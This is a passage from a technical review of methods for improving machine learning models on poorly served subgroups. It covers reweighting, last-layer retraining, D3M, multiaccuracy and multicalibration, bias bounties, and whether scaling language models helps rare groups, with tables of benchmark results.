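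These gains are surprising because few of the mistakes come from the failing group. In the example with 10,000 training examples, the group makes up 2% of the data, and the first model makes 836 mistakes, of which 52 (6%) belong to the group. So 94% of the extra weight goes to examples outside the group. If each mistake counts 20 times, the group's share of the total weight rises from 2% to 4.6%, and no multiplier can raise it above 6.2%.

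The same dilution occurs in real data sets. The worst group made up about 1% of the training examples in each of four data sets, and it made up 19% of the mistakes on Waterbirds, 9% on CelebA, 8% on CivilComments and 2% on MultiNLI.

Some of the other mistakes were useful. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, and the first model also misclassified some waterbirds on water, even though the background matches the bird in those images. When Liu and colleagues took these images off the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method was partly correcting for the general shortage of waterbirds. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group still gave 86.0%.

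Mislabelled examples are less useful to train on. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 labels are wrong and the first model disagrees with all of them. The list then contains 200 labelling mistakes, nearly four times the number of errors from the failing group, and the second model trains on each one many times. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Like Oil and Water* that deliberately corrupted training examples ended up on the list at least as often as examples from the smallest group.

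### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. If so, developers need to change only how it combines its features into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which keeps the features from standard training and fits a new last layer to data in which the groups are balanced, much as in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments with discarded data. The method needs group labels only for the examples used to fit that layer, usually the validation set.

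In a comparison by Jain and colleagues, who developed D3M, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 88.4% on CelebA's hair task. As they point out, the comparison favours the method on Waterbirds. Part of the improvement there comes from new data, because the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land and the training set only 56, so the new last layer learns from more than twice as many of these birds as the other methods do.

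### Removing the examples that do harm

D3M removes training examples instead of changing their weights. It starts from an estimate of how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example. The method treats these effects as simple sums, so the effect of removing a set of examples is the total of their separate effects. The steps are:

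1. For each group in the validation set, average the effects of each training example over the group's members.
2. Combine the group averages into one score per training example, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
3. Remove every training example with a negative score, since it does the badly served groups more harm than good.
4. Retrain on the rest.

These steps need group labels on the validation set. A second version, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels because it uses the suspect groups found by Jain and colleagues' search for predictions that depend on unusual training examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the first task, telling young faces from old ones, young women and old men are overrepresented.

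| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

In the age task, balancing the groups by discarding data would remove 30,000 of the 50,000 training examples. D3M did at least as well by removing about 10,000. Many examples in the categories with the worst scores, such as "young" people with grey hair, were mislabelled. D3M tends to discard such examples, whereas Just Train Twice would repeat them.

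Auto-D3M's results come close to those of methods that use group labels, but the MultiNLI result depended partly on human judgment. Jain and colleagues looked through the patterns the method found there and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation. A team that didn't already suspect negation would have had no reason to choose it. The method also takes a lot of computation. They trained 100 models, each on half the data, to estimate the effects.

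### The group labels hidden in the tuning

Scores for the same method differ widely between papers. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in tests by its developers, Liu and colleagues, but 63.6% in Jain and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is tuning, the choice of settings such as when to stop training and how much extra weight to give certain examples. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

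A method that needs no group labels for training may thus need them for tuning, though the number can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images were enough, but about 13 of these would be waterbirds on land, which are more common in the validation set than in the training data. A random sample of 119 examples would contain two or three members of a group that makes up 2% of cases. A team that hasn't identified the failing group also wouldn't know which group to label.

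Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested what happens without group labels at any stage. They compared 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, texts and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They tuned the methods using worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class a model recognises least well, which requires only the ordinary labels. Methods that normally use groups treated each class as a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for five methods on five of the data sets, and the average over all 12. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays.

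| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Worst-fraction training | 75.5 | 60.2 | 50.2 | 48.2 | 68.0 | 57.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| Sampling classes equally | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

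Just Train Twice was no better on average than standard training, and both did worse than sampling the classes equally, a much older and simpler technique. Last-layer retraining had the highest average, but its whole advantage over standard training came from four data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and a collection of X-rays from several hospitals. On the other eight, it averaged about half a point worse than standard training. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help when there is a spurious correlation or when one class is much rarer than another. The methods did little for groups that were simply rare, and nothing for groups that were missing from the training data.

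In a comparison on six data sets, tuning by worst-class accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 percentage points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15 points below for tuning by overall accuracy. Tuning by worst-class accuracy probably works well because the worst group in many of these data sets belongs to the rarer class, which won't be true of every unidentified group. If a group makes up 2% of each class and its error rate rises from 26% to 46%, the error rate of each class rises by only 0.4 points, which a team could easily miss.

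In the benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A hospital that chose its model by worst-group accuracy alone might detect more cases of the disease in every group but get many more false alarms.

The gaps are larger on harder tests. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models on five image collections. On one collection with four classes and 16 groups, worst-group accuracy was 29.3% with standard training, 55.8% with Just Train Twice, and 69.9% with balancing by the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% with standard training to 88.8% with Just Train Twice and 79.1% with balancing. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they tuned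 every method with group labels, and found that a bad choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points.

Newer methods have done better without group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared a method called MARLA with 24 others on seven data sets. MARLA holds back a fifth of the training data and finds the examples for which the model gives the right answer a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which these examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. When tuned by worst-class accuracy, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, and had the best result on five of the seven data sets.

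The developers ran these tests themselves, and researchers have used most of the data sets for years to design such methods. On CheXpert, MARLA scored 75.3%, no better than last-layer retraining with balanced classes. Gourabathina and colleagues also note that the method can't help if the network's features lack the necessary information, and that wrong labels can distort its results.

### Protecting the wrong groups

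*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows why using whichever group labels a team already has can fail. Its experiments are based on a real case in which a model for diagnosing chest X-rays worked better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped, and later research found that the model was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

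They recreated this situation in four data sets. In the X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to it in the test images. A team that measured accuracy by sex would see a gap and might give the two sexes equal weight. The pacemaker would remain as useful a shortcut as before, because it would still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of the training images. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis would remove the shortcut.

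As expected, dividing the data by sex or a similar trait helped only when the groups also took account of the shortcut. Averaged over the four data sets, standard training was 70.5% accurate on the worse-served of the two visible groups, such as one sex in the X-rays. Reweighting by those groups alone gave 69.4%. Reweighting by the shortcut and the answer gave 77.9% and halved the gap, and adding the visible groups to that combination raised accuracy slightly, to 79.2%.

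Alloula and colleagues report that using the groups with the visible gap made overall performance worse in 10 of 16 experiments. With reweighting methods, the worse-served group lost 1.1 points on average, less than the variation between training runs, so the evidence that the right groups help is stronger than the evidence that the wrong ones do harm. Methods that changed the network's structure or features instead of reweighting sometimes did much more harm. The benefit of using the right groups hardly changed when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong.

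Leaving a group out is a different risk. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, however the population is divided, there is at least one group whose omission means that group DRO on the remaining groups either offers no gain over standard training or can produce a model that is worse for the omitted group than standard training would.

An example with two groups shows why. Standard training finds the model with the lowest average loss. Any model that does better than this one on the first group must do worse on the second, because otherwise its average loss would be even lower. If a team knows only about the first group and trains purely to help it, any improvement will therefore raise the loss on the second.

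The theorem shows only that such a group exists, not which group it is or how much it is harmed. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. In the researchers' experiments, group DRO with incomplete groups usually beat standard training. On CheXpert, with only race known, it reached 69.6% on the worst combination of race and sex, compared with 41.7% for standard training.

Tuning with incomplete groups hurt performance more clearly. In a registry of heart patients, worst-fraction training reached 88.7% on the worst group when tuned by worst-class accuracy. It reached only 47.5% when tuned by accuracy on age groups and then measured on combinations of age and sex. The result varied a lot between runs, but the fall is several times larger than that variation.

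### More weight or more examples?

Counting each of a group's 200 examples five times gives the group the same weight as 1,000 examples would, but the model still sees only 200 different cases. If those 200 include no left-handed people, the reweighted set won't include any either. On the learning curve from the earlier worked example, 800 new examples would cut the group's error from 26.2% to 14.5%, but copies don't count as additional examples in that formula.

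Large weights also make the whole training set less informative. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. To give 200 examples as much total weight as the other 9,800, a team must count each one 49 times. The effective sample size then falls from 10,000 to 784, so a few unusual members of the small group can strongly influence the model.

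Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show the limits of giving a group extra weight. With strong regularization on Waterbirds, group DRO classified at least 97.5% of the training images correctly in every group but only 84.6% of the test images in the worst group. For the smallest group, waterbirds on land, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. More weight could correct only the few remaining training errors. Closing the rest of the gap would take new photographs of waterbirds on land or a model that generalizes better from the 56 in the training set.

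Reweighting can still help a lot when the model has the information it needs but standard training uses it poorly, as happens in the last layer on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the last layer improved results on data sets with spurious correlations or rare classes. It made no difference where a group was simply rare, because the features had to improve in those cases.

They also varied the images used to pretrain a network before it was trained on the task. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved from a standard collection to two successively larger ones. Nobody had chosen those images to help the failing groups, so this is another case in which untargeted data helped them.

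## Can a trained model be corrected for the groups it fails?

Reweighting requires retraining at least part of the model, which a customer of a commercial face-analysis service can't do. The customer can only send photographs to the service and read its answers, and perhaps pay for a few hundred labelled photographs. In the paper that contains the 2018 claim, Kim and colleagues designed a method for this situation that adjusts a finished model's predictions without access to its inner workings.

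### What multiaccuracy requires

The method aims for multiaccuracy, which means that predictions are unbiased on every group that a chosen class of tests can pick out. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability for case x, and let y(x) be the right answer, 0 or 1. A test c gives each case a number between −1 and 1. A model is multiaccurate for a class of tests C, with tolerance α, if every test c in C satisfies

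average over all cases of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α.

The simplest test gives 1 to the members of a group and 0 to everyone else. It detects predictions that are too high on average within the group, and replacing the 1 with −1 detects predictions that are too low. The class of tests might contain every combination of four recorded attributes, or every weighted sum of an image's features. Nobody has to name the groups, and they can overlap.

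Because the test averages over all cases, bias in a small group has little effect on the result. If predictions are 30 percentage points too high for a group that makes up 2% of cases, the result for that group is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the model passes if α is at least 0.006.

An unbiased model can also be inaccurate. If a group has equal numbers of women and men, and the model labels every woman a man and every man a woman, its average prediction for the group is correct. A test of the whole group would miss these errors, but a test that picked out the women would detect them. Kim and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits the error rate on a group when some test in the class nearly matches the right answers within it. If the average mismatch is τ and the group's share of cases is at least γ, the error rate is at most 2(α + τ)/γ. With α = 0.005 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 15% for a group with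 20% of cases. For a group with 2% of cases, the formula gives 150%, so it doesn't restrict the error rate.

No model that makes mistakes can pass every conceivable test, so the choice of tests decides which groups get protection.

### Multiaccuracy Boost step by step

The algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs a small audit set with right answers but no group labels. It works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, split the cases into those to which the original model answers "yes" and those to which it answers "no".
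2. In each round, take fresh audit examples and calculate the residual f(x) − y(x) for each, which is positive when the prediction is too high.
3. Fit a simple model, the auditor, that predicts the residual from a case's features. Do this for all cases together, for the "yes" cases and for the "no" cases.
4. Take the auditor whose output h(x) best matches the residuals. If the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is no more than α, stop.
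5. Otherwise, multiply the odds of each prediction in that part of the data by e^(−η·h(x)), where η sets the size of the step, and start the next round.

Suppose a network gives a woman's photograph an 80% probability of showing a man, or odds of 4 to 1. The auditor finds that predictions for similar faces are too high and assigns this photograph h = 0.5. With η = 1, the probability falls to 71%. If the next two rounds give the same h, it falls to 60% and then 47%, and the network's prediction changes to "woman".

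Splitting the cases by the model's original prediction keeps errors from cancelling out. Among the people the model classified as men, everyone it misclassified is a woman, so all the errors are in the same direction.

The corrected model consists of the original and a list of adjustments. To classify a new photograph, the customer gets the service's answer and applies the adjustments in order. Kim and colleagues kept the auditors simple because a flexible one would soon fit chance patterns in a small audit set. They used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, for faces, and a shallow decision tree for tables of data. However, a simple auditor can't detect failures whose pattern is too complicated for it to fit.

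### Convergence and "do no harm"

Kim and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, each round lowers the average loss by at least α²/16. The loss can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. If the loss starts at 0.2 and α is 0.01, there can be at most 32,000 rounds. The face experiments took seven and five rounds.

When the correction procedure stops, the model is multiaccurate for the whole class C, provided that the auditor reliably finds any test in C that the model fails and that each round has enough fresh audit examples. The total number of examples needed grows in proportion to the complexity of C and to 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance α could multiply that number by 16.

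The "do no harm" guarantee limits the damage to groups that the model already served well. For a group with a share of at least γ, it states that

error after correction ≤ 3 × error before + 4β,

provided that α ≤ βγ and that the auditor tests for that group in both directions. If the error was 5% and α is 0.001, the limit is 17% for a group with 20% of cases and 35% for a group with 2%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice. Even so, the formal protection is weak for small groups, and a group that the auditor can't pick out has none.

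### The face experiments

Kim and colleagues tried the method on their CelebA-trained gender classifier with two audit sets. One came from LFW+a, and the other consisted of 855 portraits from PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru's collection of parliamentary portraits. They tested the corrected classifiers on other faces from the same collections, 6,880 from LFW+a and 415 from PPB.

The auditor did not receive race or gender as a feature, but it learned from gender indirectly, because gender is the label in this task and the residuals depend on it. For comparison, the researchers retrained the network's last two layers on the same audit images, which requires access to the network. The table shows error rates in per cent.

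| Test faces | Original network | Multiaccuracy Boost | Last layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a: all | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Black men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Other women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Other men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| PPB: all | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Darker women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Darker men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
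| Lighter women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The correction more than halved the error on Black women in LFW+a and cut the error on darker-skinned women in PPB by more than two thirds. The corrected and retrained networks had close results in both cases. The original network misclassified 30 of the roughly 147 Black women in LFW+a's test set, the corrected network 12 and the retrained network 17. The original network misclassified 35 of the roughly 88 darker-skinned women in PPB's test set, the corrected network 11 and the retrained network 6. The researchers also report that the correction did better relative to retraining as they made the audit set smaller.

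On LFW+a, the correction raised the error rate for men to more than four times its original level, which the "do no harm" guarantee allows. The corrected model got about 170 more women right than the original and about 135 more men wrong. Overall accuracy rose by half a percentage point, about a third of the gain from retraining. The published figure of 4.1% for all faces is probably a mistake, since the rates for women and men combine to give 4.9%.

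The auditor's success also depended on which image features it used. These came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. When the researchers used the classifier's own last two layers instead, the error on darker-skinned women in PPB was 13.6% or 17.0%, compared with 12.5% with the autoencoder. They suggest that a network trained only to recognise gender keeps less information about characteristics such as skin colour. On LFW+a, the choice of features made little difference.

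Looking at the faces the auditor scores highest can help identify a failing group. On PPB, the top three in the first round were all women, both Black and white. In the second round, after one correction, the highest-scoring faces were all of darker-skinned women. A few pictures are weak evidence, but here they pointed to the group with the highest error.

### Do these results contradict the 2018 claim?

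In both experiments, new images helped groups the program had no labels for. This counts against the strong reading of the claim, but neither audit set is a good test of it.

The PPB portraits were a targeted sample, since Buolamwini and Gebru had balanced them by gender and skin type. Roughly 180 of the 855 audit images showed darker-skinned women. Black women make up 2.1% of LFW+a, so a random 855 of its faces would include about 18 Black women. The people who assembled the program's data knew which group was failing, although the program did not have that information.

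The LFW+a images were closer to what a team would collect at random. But on those images the original network did slightly better on Black women than on other women, so a correction for women in general would also fix most of the errors on Black women. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a group that made up 2% of the data and whose errors had a separate cause.

Kim and colleagues didn't directly test whether more training data would reduce errors in the failing group. A direct test would add randomly chosen faces to the CelebA training set, retrain the network and measure each group's errors again, then repeat this with faces chosen from the failing group. They varied the size of the audit set, but reported only the difference between their method and retraining, not how much each improved with extra images.

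Their experiment on census incomes comes closer. They trained a network on 27,145 people, without race or gender as features, and audited it with 3,017 more people from the same data, who weren't chosen to target any group. The error fell from 19.3% to 14.7% overall, and it also fell for each of the four combinations of race and gender. For white men, who had the highest error, it fell from 24.9% to 18.3%.

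However, the extra data may not explain the improvement. The original network was wrong about 9.3% of women, hardly better than predicting that no woman earns over $50,000, which would be wrong about 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect training of their first models may explain part of the gain. They trained separate networks for each group on the audit data alone, which gave an overall error of 19.7%, but they did not retrain the original network on all the data combined.

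A third experiment took real health records from 40,000 people and assigned them an invented disease, using a different rule for each combination of age and sex. Older women had the simplest rule, yet the network, which wasn't given age or sex, was wrong about 36.8% of them. They were the smallest group, with 15% of the data. An audit with 4,000 more people from the same source reduced their error to 26.5%, and the other three groups improved by one to two points. A network trained only on the roughly 600 older women in the audit set was wrong 37.6% of the time. This suggests that correcting an existing model can take much less data than training a new one.

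### Multicalibration

Multiaccuracy checks only a group's average prediction. Suppose a lender's model gives half of a group a 30% chance of repaying and the other half 70%, when 50% of each half repay. The group's average prediction is right, so a test of the whole group finds no bias. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter requirement that this model fails. Among the members of any group in the class who receive a prediction of v, the outcome must occur for about a share v.

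Ordinary calibration checks that predicted rates match actual rates across the whole population or within a few large groups, but it can still allow unfairness. A lender could predict the average repayment rate of a poorer community for everyone in it. These predictions would be calibrated for the community but would hurt the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if some rule in the class it checks can identify those members from the recorded data.

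The original algorithm finds and removes violations one at a time. If 200 members of a group have a predicted risk of 30% and 90 of them had the outcome, it changes their prediction to 45%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any model this way without making it less accurate overall, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. They also show that the computation is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem that limits Kearns and colleagues' audits.

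A multicalibrated model can still have very different error rates on different groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast that, on each of ten days, puts the chance of rain at 80% in one city and 20% in another. If it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The first city's mayor could still complain that the forecast gave its sunny days a higher chance of rain than the second city's, but nobody could have done better because nothing known in advance distinguished each city's sunny days from its rainy ones.

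The same applies to a group whose recorded features carry too little information. If half of its members are sick and the features don't distinguish them from the healthy half, the best corrected prediction is 50% for everyone in the group. A doctor then knows that the model is no use for these patients, but any yes-or-no answer based on it will be wrong half the time.

### How much data multicalibration needs

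Researchers did not establish how much data multicalibration needs until 2026, when *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error in the worst group. A group's error is the sum, over all predicted values, of the gap between prediction and outcome, with each gap weighted by the share of all cases it affects. Calibrating for the whole population, or for a fixed number of groups, takes about 1/ε² examples. The guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm required about 1/ε⁷.

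Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the data needed by eight rather than four. Because the error is weighted by each group's share of cases, protecting a small group requires a small ε. A five-point gap across a whole group that makes up 2% of cases adds only 0.001 to the weighted error. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the data needed by 125,000 under the first rate and by 2,500 under the second. These are worst-case rates without constants, so a team can't use them to calculate how many examples it needs.

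Methods that reach the best rate go through the groups one by one, which is impossible when the groups are, say, all those that small decision trees can define from a patient's records. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studied methods that can only search the groups by running a learning algorithm, as Kim and colleagues' auditor does. These methods need about d/ε³ examples, where d measures the complexity of the class of groups. For complex classes, no method that runs the learning algorithm a reasonable number of times can do better. A method that could go through the groups one by one would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples.

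Okoroafor also shows that for some classes of groups, training a multicalibrated model is computationally easier than measuring how far a given model is from being multicalibrated. A regulator checking a company's model could therefore face a harder problem than the company did in training it, if both care about the same very large class of groups.

### When correction is unnecessary

Many models may not need these corrections. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on models for five tables of data, with 10 to 20 groups for each table. They compared two families of multicalibration algorithms, the original and one from 2023, with isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve to the predictions for everyone, much like the recalibration in the 2026 intensive-care study.

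The table shows smoothed calibration errors for the worst group in MEPS, a survey of American medical care. Each error is roughly the average gap between prediction and outcome, in percentage points.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | 2023 algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
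| Decision tree | 16.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Correction did not significantly improve the first three models, whose predictions were already fairly well calibrated overall, but it helped the other three, whose predictions were not. On a set of mortgage records, however, it improved the first three by 3 to 7 points.

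The original algorithm produces the same result and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six models. This is probably because Hansen and colleagues also tried giving all the training data to the correction and none to the underlying model, and this setting scored best. If so, the algorithm replaced the support vector machine with a new model built from the groups, although they describe the gains for the last three models as the effect of correcting them.

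The results were better for images and text. Correction reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments, including one on images of tissue samples, where it fell from 7 points to 2. For online comments, the original algorithm reduced the error from 6.0 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2 with far less computation. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first.

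Correction also requires holding back some training data, because a network usually fits its training examples so well that its faults no longer show up on them. On the mortgage records, the setting that was best for the worst group held back 40% of the training data and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Hansen and colleagues also considered only groups with more than 0.5% of the data, because the algorithms overfit on smaller ones.

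The study covered only groups that somebody had defined beforehand, such as Black women or married people over 60, so it can't show that a model with good results is calibrated for a group nobody listed. A well-calibrated model can also still make many errors.

### Correction on a large scale

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a version of multicalibration that Meta uses on hundreds of models, producing over a million predictions per second. They argue that companies had rarely used multicalibration partly because existing methods require someone to define the groups. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and looks for groups defined by those features.

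The program trains a set of decision trees to correct the original model, with the model's own prediction included as a feature. A tree can then single out a group such as users under 25 in one country with a prediction above 80%. Corrections in one place can cause new errors elsewhere, so the program repeats the process using the corrected predictions. It stops before the average loss on held-out data begins to rise. If even the first round raises that loss, it leaves the original model unchanged.

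Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. Platt scaling fits one S-shaped curve to all predictions. On another internal system with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved the average loss for 88.7% of them and overall calibration for 86.0%.

These gains look larger than those Hansen and colleagues found on tabular data. Meta's models may have been less well calibrated before correction, and the correction probably had more data to learn from. However, the production figures measure overall performance and don't show how the worst-served groups fared. The stopping rule also protects only average performance, so a correction can pass it if it helps most users but harms a group that makes up 2% of them.

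### Proxies for missing labels

Sometimes a team knows which group it is worried about but has no labels for it. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) ask what the team can learn from a proxy, a model that guesses group membership from other features. Somebody must build the proxy on a separate data set that does contain the labels, and report its error rate. They prove that

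calibration error on the true group ≤ calibration error on the proxy group + F,

where F is the smaller of the proxy's error rate and √(model's average squared error × proxy's error rate). If the proxy is wrong about 4% of people and the model's squared error is 0.16, F is 0.04. If the squared error is only 0.01, F is 0.02. The same bound holds for multiaccuracy.

Correcting the model on the proxy groups lowers the limit. For decision trees, it fell from 0.21 to 0.13 on census incomes, from 0.25 to 0.09 on public health insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 on chest X-rays. The researchers had removed the sex column from the insurance data, but a column recording whether a person had recently given birth helped the proxy identify women. Further correction made almost no difference for a logistic regression and a neural network on the X-rays, whose limits were already 0.11 and 0.12. This agrees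 with Hansen and colleagues' results.

The figures are upper limits, not measured errors, and they are less reassuring for small groups. Bharti and colleagues weight a group's error by its share of the population, so the weighted error for a group with 2% of cases can never exceed 0.02, however badly the model performs on it. A limit of 0.13 therefore gives no information about that group. Someone must also have named the group before a proxy can be used.

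The right answers may be missing instead. A hospital might have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a much larger set of untested patients. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration errors from such data. Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease and 30% of confirmed cases are in a certain group. Sick members of that group then make up 3% of all patients. If the model's predictions imply only 2%, it underestimates the group's risk. The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the overall rate and that confirmed cases are typical of all cases. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the estimate for that group will be too low, and a correction based on it would preserve the doctors' bias.

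### Bias bounties as an algorithm

People can take the place of the auditor. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) propose that a company invite outsiders to submit a rule that identifies a group and a model that does better on that group than the company's model does. The submitted model shows that improvement is possible, so requiring one excludes cases that are just hard, such as faces hidden behind an object.

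The company uses held-back data to calculate how much each submission lowers the overall error, multiplying the group's share of cases by the reduction in the group's error. If the result is large enough, the company adds a rule to its model that uses the new model for members of this group and the old one for everyone else. Cutting the error from 40% to 15% for a group with 2% of cases lowers the overall error by half a percentage point. If each accepted submission must lower the overall error by at least that much and the model starts with a 10% error rate, the company can accept at most 20 submissions, so it can limit the total prize money in advance.

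Groups can overlap, so a new rule may undo an earlier improvement. Suppose the company has accepted a rule for young people and then accepts one for women that is worse for young women. After each change, the program checks whether an earlier version of the model did better on any previously accepted group. If so, it uses the earlier version for that group.

The formal guarantees are again weak for small groups. With a threshold of half a percentage point of overall error, the error on an accepted group that makes up 2% of cases could still rise by 25 points. The theorem on checking submissions would require more than five billion held-back examples to cover 1,000 submissions at that threshold with a 5% risk of failure. Globus-Harris and colleagues simply held back a fifth of each data set in their experiments on American census data.

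The researchers started from a deliberately crude model and submitted rules for up to 11 demographic groups, one at a time. Once the program had accepted a group's rule, the error for that group never rose on test data. Groups without an accepted rule had no such protection. In predictions of income in Oregon, the error for Native Americans rose considerably after the program accepted rules for young and middle-aged people. Correcting a model for identified groups can therefore harm a group that no one has identified.

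In an employment task, the program eventually stopped using the models trained only on data from Black people, Native Americans or people of "some other race" for some members of those groups. An earlier version of the combined model, which was also trained on other people's data, worked better for them.

The researchers point out that a bounty can't correct for missing group members or unrecorded features, but it can help a company recognise these problems. If many people have tried and failed to lower a group's error, the existing data probably can't support a better model for that group, and the company has a reason to collect new data about its members. High error for a group that nobody has submitted isn't evidence that the data is inadequate, because a better model might be possible with the existing data.

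## Does the problem remain in language models trained on very large datasets?

Most of the models discussed so far learned a single task from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples. A large language model learns to predict the next word in text from websites, books and computer code, and people then use it for thousands of tasks. These models are the best argument against the 2018 claim because, as developers trained larger models on more text, the models improved at almost everything, including tasks for which nobody had collected examples. If they improve on the failing groups too, developers may not need to identify those groups.

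### The objection from scale

The size of the dataset is part of the explanation, since a group that accounts for one word in 100,000 still contributes 100 million words to a training set of 10 trillion. A language model can also learn much of what it needs for one group from other groups' text, because skills such as arithmetic are the same for everyone. A larger model has more capacity to handle rare cases without doing worse on common ones.

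Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compared smaller and larger versions of two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger versions were better at predicting vernacular and non-standard spellings, which are rare in most text. The versions differed in model size, not just data, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. But in the face-recognition experiments, adding people from any racial group improved the scores for every group, which also shows that data can help groups it wasn't chosen to help.

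All this is strong evidence against the strong version of the claim, that untargeted data doesn't help a failing group. A weaker version could still be true, because average performance can rise even if some groups don't improve, or improve so slowly that untargeted data is a poor way to help them.

### What a scaling law can hide

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the size of its training set, its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it. They are usually power laws, in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that such a law describes average performance on a chosen test set and may not hold for every group of people.

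Suppose that each tenfold increase in data halves the error on 98% of test questions and does nothing for the other 2%.

| Training data | Error on the 98% | Error on the 2% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 40% | 50% | 40.2% |
| 10 times as much | 20% | 50% | 20.6% |
| 100 times as much | 10% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 times as much | 5% | 50% | 5.9% |

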